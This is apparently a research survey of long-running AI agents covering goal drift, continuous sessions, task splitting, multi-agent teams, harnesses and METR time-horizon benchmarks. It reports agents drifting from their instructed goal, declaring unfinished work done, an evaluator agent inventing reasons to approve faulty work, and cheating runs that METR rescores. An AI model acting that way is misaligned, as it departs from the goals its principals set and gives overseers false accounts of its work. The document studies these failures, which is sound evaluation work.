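An agent can also carry out each step competently and gradually stop pursuing the goal it received. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the context, tells the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it holds. News articles and emails then argue for the other aim without ordering the agent to change course. Each stock serves one aim or the other, so purchases reveal which one the agent is following:

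$$\text{drift} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}})$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of the available money that the agent invests as instructed. The agent is under pressure in the test run but not in the baseline run. If the share falls from 80% in the baseline run to 60% in the test run, the drift score is 0.2. A separate score covers inaction, when the agent keeps stocks it should have sold.

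With a plain instruction to maximise profit, the four models tested ended with drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then cut emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. In 240 runs, some with 64 such steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old stocks.

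Arike and colleagues then tested whether distance from the instruction caused the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. This points to the agent imitating its earlier behaviour, much like self-conditioning. The evidence is only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. In addition, an agent that copied the nonsense received the maximum drift score even though it had not adopted the rival goal.

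Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the 30-step profit test and found almost no drift in GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other newer models. They then had these models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually recognised the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in the longest version with a change of goals.

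In that longest version, most models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited, so some of the drift was more a failure to correct old holdings than a change of goal. The effect also depended on the setting, as most models recovered from the inherited drift when Menon and colleagues had agents put patients in order in a simulated emergency room.

Both simulations put the agent under unusually persistent pressure. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) studies the same question in more realistic programming tasks, where the system prompt sets a constraint that favours one value over another, such as efficiency over security. Agents broke some constraints much more often than others, depending on which values were in conflict, so an agent's adherence to one instruction is weak evidence that it will follow another.

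### Work left over from earlier tasks

Most tests start each task with an empty context and fresh files, while people often keep one session open for days. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) compared fresh starts with continuous sessions, using the same tasks and checkers. An assistant handled up to 20 requests involving email, calendars and contacts, and a coding agent worked through up to 40 software problems in a row. The researchers reset the code to the correct starting point before each problem, but the coding agent kept its conversation and its own files.

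The average success rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within 2 percentage points of their rates in fresh sessions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell by 5.9 points. Drops in consistency were more widespread. On the coding problems, GPT-5.4's average fell by only 0.2 points, but the share it solved in all three runs (pass^3) fell by 7.6 points.

All three models also did less work per task, writing 20% to 60% less text in most settings. This was partly because they sensibly reused what they had learned about the code, but reuse also spread mistakes. One agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, then reused it in later tasks without checking for more. Runs whose scripts had fixed limits like this succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 87% for runs whose scripts checked that they had retrieved everything. The agents chose which scripts to write, so other differences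 between the runs may explain part of the gap.

A larger context window did not help. When Froger and colleagues raised the limit on the coding problems from 200,000 to 1 million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points below its fresh-session result, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points below and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 15.1 points below. The agents did worse even though they had lost less information to summaries. On the assistant tasks, cutting the window to 32,000 tokens lowered success by 2 to 12 points even in fresh sessions, because the harness had to summarise so often.

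Training can reduce the problem. Froger and colleagues trained Muse Glimmer-30B, a small model from Meta, by rewarding it for success on assistant tasks. In the full method, each training run began with about 100,000 tokens of earlier work, most of it unsuccessful, and continued through six new tasks. They then tested the model on the coding problems, a kind of work absent from this training:

| Training | Success in fresh sessions | Success in continuous sessions |
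|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| Six tasks in a row | 47.6% | 36.9% |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six tasks in a row after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% |

Success in fresh sessions barely changed, so the model had mainly learned to work with a long history rather than to program better. Most of the gain came from practising with such a history. Training on six tasks in a row added little accuracy but shortened the agent's work. In continuous sessions, the agent trained with the full method ran tests more than twice as often as the original model. The result covers one 30-billion-parameter model, and the frontier models had much smaller losses to recover.

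### Consistent and random errors

The experiments so far ask what makes errors more frequent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that fails repeatedly fails in the same way each time. They ran models many times on the same questions and split the error into a consistent part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{total variance}}{\text{total error}}$$

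For a test that a run passes with probability $p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, which add up to the failure rate, $1-p$. Of the two agents from the first section that each succeed on 80% of billing systems, the one that always fails the same two systems has an incoherence of 0%, and the one that fails at random has an incoherence of 80%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, software problems and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Longer attempts tend to occur on harder questions, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question by median length. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar.

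This still does not prove that length causes randomness, because a confused model may reason for longer. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to their number and left bias unchanged. This favours rerunning an agent and voting on the results when it can safely start again. Incoherence measures only the share of error that is random, so a better model can be more incoherent and still fail less often.

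### How well the explanations hold up

None of these experiments tests all the proposed causes together, but several isolate one of them.

| Proposed cause | Most direct test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the context | Sinha and colleagues vary the errors and keep the length fixed | A simple sum, and reasoning removed the effect |
| Length of context | Froger and colleagues enlarge the window | A larger window also keeps more old mistakes |
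| Number of steps | Mittal puts many operations into one message | Older models, and more operations also mean more text |
| Drift from the instruction | Arike and colleagues replace earlier behaviour with filler | Older models and few significant results |
| Leftover state | Pakhomov and colleagues keep the history and change the database | The researchers created the mismatches |

The results on reasoning appear to conflict. With reasoning, Qwen3 was no longer affected by its own wrong totals, but reasoning models still inherited drift in the investment fund task, and false confirmations misled most of the newer models in AppWorld. The results probably differ because of where the correct information was. The running-total task gave the model every number it needed for the next addition. In AppWorld, an agent that trusted a false confirmation had to query the database to discover the problem,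 because thinking more about the same history would not have revealed it.

The findings on length are easier to reconcile. The largest models that Sinha and colleagues tested handled 100 short exchanges, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded less often in sessions of up to 900,000 tokens. But those sessions also contained more old assumptions and abandoned attempts, so the drop in success cannot be attributed to length alone. Separating the effect of length from the effect of this outdated material would require equally long histories with and without it, each paired with files that match that history.

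## How agents split long tasks and which ways work better

Long runs accumulate mistakes, outdated assumptions and wrong files, as the experiments in the previous section showed. Splitting the work can limit this because a subtask can start with a short history and end with a result that a checker can test before later work depends on it. But each split also creates a handover, which may leave out information the next stage needs. Designs for long tasks differ mainly in where they split the work and what information they pass on.

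### Four ways to divide a task

The simplest design does not split the task in advance. *ReAct* (2022), short for "reasoning and acting", had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, and added the result of each action to the context. In the billing example, the agent writes that it needs to find every call to the old library, searches the code, reads the matches and then chooses a file to open. It can respond to surprises immediately, but by step 30 it has to work out which files remain from its history alone.

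On questions that required looking up facts in Wikipedia, ReAct did better than acting without written reasoning and about as well as reasoning without lookups. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later traced ReAct's success on simulated household tasks to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test problems. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms affected the results. Current models learn to use tools during training, so this criticism matters less for them.

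Plan-and-Solve, a 2023 prompting method, has the model write a plan that divides the problem into parts and then carry out the parts in order. It was tested on reasoning problems that a model answers in one reply. For the billing move, the plan might be to list the calls to the old library, change the charging code, change the refund code and run the tests. The plan makes the agent less likely to forget refunds. However, the agent writes it before reading most of the code, so if it wrongly assumes that both libraries use cents, the mistake affects every subtask.

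In *ADaPT* (2023), an executor first attempts the whole task, and a planner splits it into subtasks only if the executor fails. The process repeats for any subtask that also fails. The billing agent might succeed with charges but fail with refunds, which the planner would then split into domestic and foreign-currency refunds. In three simulated environments, ADaPT's success rates were higher than those of earlier methods by up to 27 to 33 percentage points, depending on the environment. The method depends on the executor recognizing when it has failed. If code with the wrong currency unit passes the tests, the executor reports success and the planner never splits the task.

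In the fourth design, a lead agent hands subtasks to other agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a lead agent that saves its plan outside the context window and then starts three to five subagents. Each subagent has its own context window, searches the web, and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings, starts more subagents if something is missing, and passes the result to another agent, which adds citations.

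The lead agent has to give its subagents specific instructions. When it told them only to research the semiconductor shortage, one explored the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic found that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

For the billing move, a lead agent could give each of the ten countries' systems to a different subagent and then merge the changes. This works well if the systems are separate. If they share a file that converts amounts, the subagents may make incompatible edits to it.

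Current agents combine these designs. According to METR (2026), Codex runs a simple loop of single actions, much like ReAct's. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. Both harnesses prompt the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks, so the agent works from a plan it can revise.

### Carrying work across context windows and crashes

An agent whose task outlasts its context window needs a way to carry information forward. Compaction, which replaces the history with a summary, is often not enough. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes two ways Claude Opus 4.5 failed when building a web application over many context windows. It tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in the project,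 a new session would see that much of the application existed and declare the job done.

Anthropic addressed this by using the first session only to prepare the work. In that session, the agent writes a start-up script, a progress file and a list of features, and saves them in a version control system so that an agent can restore earlier versions. In Anthropic's example, the list contained more than 200 features, each with test steps and an initial status of "failing". In each later session, the agent does a limited amount of work, updates the notes and leaves the code in working order.

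For the billing move, the list could have an entry for each operation in each country, such as "refund a Swiss customer in full". An agent starting the fifth session would see that Swiss refunds still fail, even if the code looks complete.

Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) calls notes on failed approaches the most important part of the progress file, because later sessions will otherwise try those approaches again. It also recommends saving a version after every meaningful unit of work.

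A harness can also do a context reset, which clears the context window and starts a new agent with only the handover notes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as its context window filled, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, but resets did. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not do this, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight" for the newer model.

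Fresh starts may still help on much longer runs. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) cites a comparison between coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens and repeated independent attempts. The long sessions improved faster at first but later fell behind, so several shorter sessions can achieve more than one long session on the same budget. The paper also explains that CORAL, a research harness, resumes an agent's old conversation after a restart, so an agent that had decided to stop mostly makes the same decision again.

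Summaries and handover notes discard information before anyone knows whether the agent will need it. To avoid this, Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps a complete log of events outside the context window. The harness can retrieve any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular change. If the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event.

Durable execution applies a similar idea to programs in general. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* explains that the software running the program records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program restarts from the beginning but uses the recorded results instead of repeating completed steps. Suppose the billing agent has opened a test account with the new payments provider and asked finance to approve the contract, and its server restarts while it waits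 for an answer. The restarted program takes the account number and the request from the record, so the agent does not open a second account or ask finance again.

A recovered run can still be wrong, because the replay also restores any mistake in the record. If the agent wrongly concluded at step 6 that both libraries use cents, it will continue from that conclusion after the crash.

A crash can also occur after an action has taken effect but before the system records it. For example, a payment provider may charge a card just before the agent's server stops. On restart, the harness finds no record of the charge and sends it again. Giving each charge a unique number lets the provider recognise the repeat, but not every outside system supports this.

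Conditions may also change while the agent waits. For example, a supplier may raise its price after the agent has placed an order, leaving the recorded price out of date. After a recovery, an agent should check the current state of anything it is about to change. In the AppWorld experiment described earlier, agents completed far fewer tasks after seeing confirmation of a change that had not taken effect.

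### Order, checks and going back

An agent should start with the subtasks that other work depends on. If it is moving several countries' billing systems to a new library, for example, the code that converts amounts has to be right before any of those systems uses it, but the countries can be moved in any order. The best time to test a result is just before other work starts to depend on it. If a trial charge of €20 at step 7 comes out as €2,000, the agent can correct the currency unit before the next 30 steps build on the mistake.

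Anthropic's guide to scientific work recommends giving the agent a "test oracle", a reliable reference for checking its results, such as an existing program or a set of tests. In the guide's main example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that predicts the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. The agent compared its results with those of CLASS, an established program for the same calculation, and came within 1% of them over a few days. Anthropic considers a single agent working in sequence better suited to this calculation than a parallel team like the one that built its C compiler, because an error in one part silently distorts the parts that follow.

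Test output can fill an agent's context window, and the agent may spend hours running tests without making progress. Anthropic recommends printing only a few lines of output and saving the rest to a file that the agent can search.

Agents tend to praise their own work, and some qualities, such as whether an application is pleasant to use, are hard to test automatically. To build applications, Anthropic therefore used three agents: a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator that checks it. The planner expands a short request into a product description but leaves out technical details, because a mistake in them would spread to everything built from the description. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on what will count as done. The evaluator then clicks through the running application and fails the stage if any score is too low.

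At first, the evaluator found real faults but then came up with reasons to approve the work anyway. Anthropic had to revise the evaluator's instructions several times, but found this much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

In one comparison, a single agent and the three-agent harness each used Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making video games. The single agent's game did not respond to the controls, while the harness produced a playable one at more than 20 times the cost. The engineer who designed the harness judged this single example, and the difference in spending makes it impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from dividing the work.

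The "Ralph loop" is a less resource-intensive check that prompts an agent that has stopped to confirm whether it has finished, and lets it continue if it has not. This helps when an agent stops early, but it relies on the agent's own judgement. For example, a billing agent that has misinterpreted the currency unit may confirm that everything works.

Agents also need to abandon plans that aren't working. METR observed Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code following a four-step plan and finding only at step 4 that its solution was poor. The agent submitted that solution instead of trying another approach. METR suggests that the model may avoid reopening items it has already ticked off.

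Several failures with a common cause are a sign that an agent should go back to earlier work. If amounts in three countries are wrong by a factor of 100, the agent should fix the shared conversion code and rerun the tests that depend on it, because patching each country separately would leave the original mistake in place. Keeping earlier versions also helps when there is no clear error. Anthropic's engineer sometimes preferred a website design from the middle of a run to the final one.

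Some decisions should go to a person, especially when an action is hard to undo or the request leaves an important choice open. For example, the billing agent should ask before charging real customers, or when nobody has specified how to round refunds. Users can settle many of these questions before the run starts, and Anthropic advises them to spend most of their time on the project brief. It also describes a shared file that the harness checks for new instructions, so people can redirect the agent during a run.

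### A million steps in one-step pieces

The most extreme test of splitting is the error-free million-step run by Meyerson and colleagues, whose voting formula appeared earlier. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In the earlier tests they cite, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), then failed almost completely as the number of disks grew.

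Meyerson and colleagues made every move a separate subtask. The model received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. The harness repeated the request for each move until one answer led by three votes. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering.

Small subtasks made the voting affordable. If a subtask contains $m$ steps, a vote is right only if all $m$ steps are right. For the same winning margin, the cost relative to voting on single steps is therefore about

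$$\frac{1}{p^{\,m-1}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that one step is right. At 99% accuracy, voting on blocks of 100 steps costs about 2.7 times as much as voting on single steps. With blocks of 1,000 steps, it costs about 23,000 times as much, because complete and correct answers become so rare.

The main limitation of this result is that the prompt contained a correct strategy, so the model never had to choose an approach or define the subtasks. The billing agent has to find out which files matter, and may find halfway through that its plan is wrong. The puzzle also has one right move at each step, and its position fits in a short message, so a handover loses no information.

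Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy to test whether models could carry out a known plan. They acknowledge that a short conventional program could solve the puzzle. They also tried a version in which agents propose the splits and vote on them. Early results on multiplying large numbers were promising, but multiplication also has exact answers and well-known ways to divide it. The experiment therefore shows that splitting and voting can make a known procedure extremely reliable, but not whether agents can find such a procedure for ordinary work.

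### One agent or several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and single agents and teams had the same tools and similar total computing budgets. In one team design, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. The other designs used a lead agent, discussion among equals, or both.

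| Type of work | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

By average success rate across models, teams did best on financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another looked at news and a third studied the company's operations. They did worst on crafting, where each action changes the materials available for the next. In one crafting task, a team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could do the whole task in three steps.

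Averaged over all benchmarks and team designs, teams and single agents performed almost the same, but teams needed much more communication. Teams with a lead agent took about 28 turns per task, compared with 7 for a single agent, and achieved about a third as many successes per token.

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The results in the table fit this rule only loosely. A single agent succeeded on well over 45% of office tasks, yet one team design did slightly better. On command-line tasks, the single agent succeeded less than 45% of the time, but using a team improved results very little.

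The statistical evidence for the threshold is also weak. Kim and colleagues initially found in a regression that teams helped less where single agents did better. After accounting for correlation between results from the same benchmark, they could describe this only as a possible pattern. The single-agent success rate remained a significant predictor of overall success, but this mainly means that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for a team.

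These results are also limited as evidence about long tasks because single agents averaged only seven turns, far fewer than in a run that lasts hours. Kim and colleagues used 20 tasks per combination on the two software benchmarks, so each score there is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

Other comparisons have shown larger gains. On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. But Anthropic also reports that its agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, while multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. In a separate analysis of a web-research benchmark, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so the team's advantage may come largely from using more tokens.

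Teams of agents can lose their advantage over a single agent when both have the same token budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared the two using equal numbers of reasoning tokens on questions that require combining several facts, and single agents did at least as well. *PACE* (2026) reports a similar comparison at different budgets. With 100 tokens, agents that debated one another led by 7.7 percentage points, but the limit cut off both systems' reasoning. With 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, single agents led by 2.3 to 3.5 points.

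*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* explains this with a result from information theory. If an agent turns its context $C$ into a message $M$ for another agent, the message cannot contain more information about the right answer $Y$ than the context did:

$$I(Y;M) \leq I(Y;C)$$

A model that used its context perfectly would therefore gain nothing from getting a summary instead. But irrelevant text can distract real models, as Serval's counting experiment showed, so an accurate summary may help. The inequality explains what a handover can lose, but it does not prove that single agents always do better.

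A larger iteration budget does not always help a single agent. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) raised a single agent's limit from 100 to 200 iterations on PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce AI research papers, and the score hardly changed. With the model MiniMax 2.5, a multi-agent system called CAID scored more than 25 percentage points higher than the single agent.

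These findings are compatible. On short questions, one agent can use its budget well, and passing work between agents mainly loses information. On a large project, one agent may stop early or lose track of the work, while several agents with separate contexts can use a larger budget. PaperBench is closer to the long tasks this report covers, but CAID's experiment limited iterations, so its result does not show that a team does better with the same number of tokens.

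A single agent can also get some of the benefits of specialised subagents by loading instructions, often called skills, for one kind of work at a time. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that this approach can perform nearly as well as a team of agents while using far fewer tokens. It worked less well when there were too many skills, especially when several had similar meanings. Organising the skills into groups reduced the problem.

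### How teams of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identifies 14 types of failure from records of multi-agent runs. The classification had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues summarise the failures in three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents and inadequate verification.

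In the billing example, a lead agent might not tell its subagents that refunds are part of the job. Two subagents might change the shared conversion code in different ways. Or the lead agent might merge ten sets of changes after checking only that each subagent reported success. Better models may make some of these mistakes less often, but a model cannot follow an instruction it never received. The classification is based on multi-agent runs, so it does not show how many of the tasks a single agent would have completed.

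Kim and colleagues found that errors from overlooking earlier information fell from 16–25% in the baseline to 8% with a lead agent, which could compare the subagents' results. Coordination introduced new errors, at rates of 2% with a lead agent and 12% when subagents could also talk to one another. The extra communication gave subagents more chances to misunderstand messages or work from different versions of the facts.

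Kim and colleagues also report that agents working separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents working under a lead agent. These figures estimate the extra work caused by errors, based on the records of each run. Measured by failed tasks, teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents.

### How much the harness matters

METR tested whether models can finish longer tasks in popular coding harnesses than in METR's own simpler ones. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a basic ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR harness in which some subagents propose actions and others rate them before each step. METR then repeatedly resampled the results to see how often each harness did better.

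Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of samples, which is practically a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of samples, but neither difference was statistically significant. When METR raised the token limit for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex produced much of the recent improvement in real work, and that METR misses this improvement by testing models in its own harness. METR's comparison is evidence against this for fully autonomous tasks. But Claude Code and Codex usually work with a user who can answer questions and correct mistakes, and METR's tests have no user. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex still offered to make further changes if the user wanted them.

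The result also seems to conflict with the recurring finding in Chen and colleagues' survey that better harnesses let the same model finish longer tasks. However, the harnesses METR compared already gave the model suitable tools and a way to act on the results. Lacking these can severely limit a model, but once a harness has them, further refinements may add little. METR also did not test designs in which an independent evaluator checks the finished product.

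How much a design helps can depend on the model. Anthropic's harness for building applications originally made Claude Opus 4.5 work on one feature at a time. Anthropic removed this division for Claude Opus 4.6, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without it. Anthropic kept the planner, because the generator otherwise built simpler applications, and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. One test produced a music program in about four hours for $124, and the evaluator still found that users could not move clips on the timeline and that the recording button did not record.

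Anthropic did not report repeated runs of these versions, so the evidence is mostly one engineer's experience. It suggests removing parts of a harness one at a time when a new model arrives and measuring the effect. In this case, a stronger model needed less help dividing the work but still benefited from an outside check.

### Which tasks are worth splitting

Parallel subtasks work best when the parts are independent, as in reading many separate sources. Splitting is riskier when the parts share files or decisions, because one agent's change can invalidate another's work. Splitting sequential work into smaller subtasks can still help if one agent completes and tests each part before starting the next.

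Quick, reliable checks matter as much as independence. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of moving each country's billing system correctly, independently of the others. Giving the ten countries to ten subagents saves time, but the chance that all ten are correct is still $0.8^{10}$, or 11%. If a perfect checker allows up to three independent attempts per country, the chance rises to 92%. If the checker misses half of the wrong results, the chance is about 30%.

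For the billing move, one agent could sensibly start by changing the shared conversion code and testing it with trial charges. Separate agents could then handle the ten countries without permission to edit the shared code. One agent would merge their changes and rerun all the tests, since systems that work separately may still fail when combined. If the countries' systems turned out to share most of their code, a single agent handling them in order would probably work better.

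## Benchmarks that measure the length of task an agent can finish

The previous section compared coding harnesses using METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of the length of task an agent can finish. The horizon expresses ability in hours of human work, so it is easy to understand and plot over several years. But it is estimated from a few hundred tasks, and for the strongest models the estimate depends on only a small number of them.

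### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts with a fixed suite of tasks, and the January 2026 version has 228. Of these, 66 are very short software tasks, 157 are mostly longer problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and five require the agent to optimise part of a machine-learning project. The tasks take a human from about one second to more than 20 hours, and a program scores each attempt.

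METR times professionals who have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 4$ hours, while the ordinary average is 5. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's figure for those.

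METR then runs the agent six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time, and reviewers rescore runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\bigl(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's length in human time, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the success rate is 50%. METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most likely, which means maximising

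$$\sum_{\text{tasks}} w\,\bigl[S \ln p + (1-S)\ln(1-p)\bigr]$$

where $S$ is the share of runs that succeeded on a task and $p$ is the success rate on the curve. The weight $w$ is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so a group of 20 similar tasks does not dominate the result.

To read off the horizon at another success rate $q$, solve the curve for $t$:

$$t_q = h \times 2^{-\ln\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}$$

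A hypothetical agent with $h = 16$ hours and a slope of $\beta = 0.6$ has an 80% horizon of $16/2^{2.31}$, or about 3.2 hours, where the exponent is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$ divided by 0.6. This is the logistic figure in the earlier comparison of curves. With a slope of 1.2, the horizon would be 7.2 hours. Some of METR's notes use natural logarithms instead of base 2, which changes the slope of 0.6 to 0.87.

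| Task length | Success rate of the invented agent |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 4 hours | 77% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

For the confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples the task families, the tasks within them and the attempts, and fits the curve again each time.

The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how long a capable newcomer would take to do the task, not how long the agent runs. METR's professionals see each task for the first time, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. A billing migration that takes such a person two days might take the engineer who wrote the code half a day. An agent with a 16-hour horizon also doesn't necessarily have an even chance of finishing every 16-hour task.

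### Results up to the limit of the suite

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows five of those estimates, followed by the figure Cotra (2026) gives for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

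| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows predate a correction in March 2026 that lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

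The new suite also changed the measured speed of progress. The doubling time fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Estimates for older models fell, by 57% for one version of GPT-4, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, but that comparison uses the old estimates for models from before 2023.

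By early 2026, the best models were close to the upper limit of the suite. METR must see the agent fail enough tasks to find the length at which success falls to 50%, and few tasks were left that the best models failed. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice the length of the longest task. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

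Progress was nevertheless fast enough to surprise people who follow it closely. In mid-January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, already had an estimated horizon half that long.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working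 week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

Those figures fit the earlier measurements. A task length of 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra. This comparison assumes that "a working week" refers to a 50% success rate. If it referred to 80%, progress would have been considerably faster.

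### Tasks that require judgement

Measuring a time horizon requires tasks with a clear pass or fail, and AI companies can train models on the same kind of task. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and receives a reward for correct answers. This works well for code and mathematics but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

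METR has therefore begun to test work that requires judgement. In its September 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR used five tasks to examine how much the model might speed up AI research. The tasks included a low-budget version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. METR had access to the model for ten working days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

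The November update included similar work. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its employees considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

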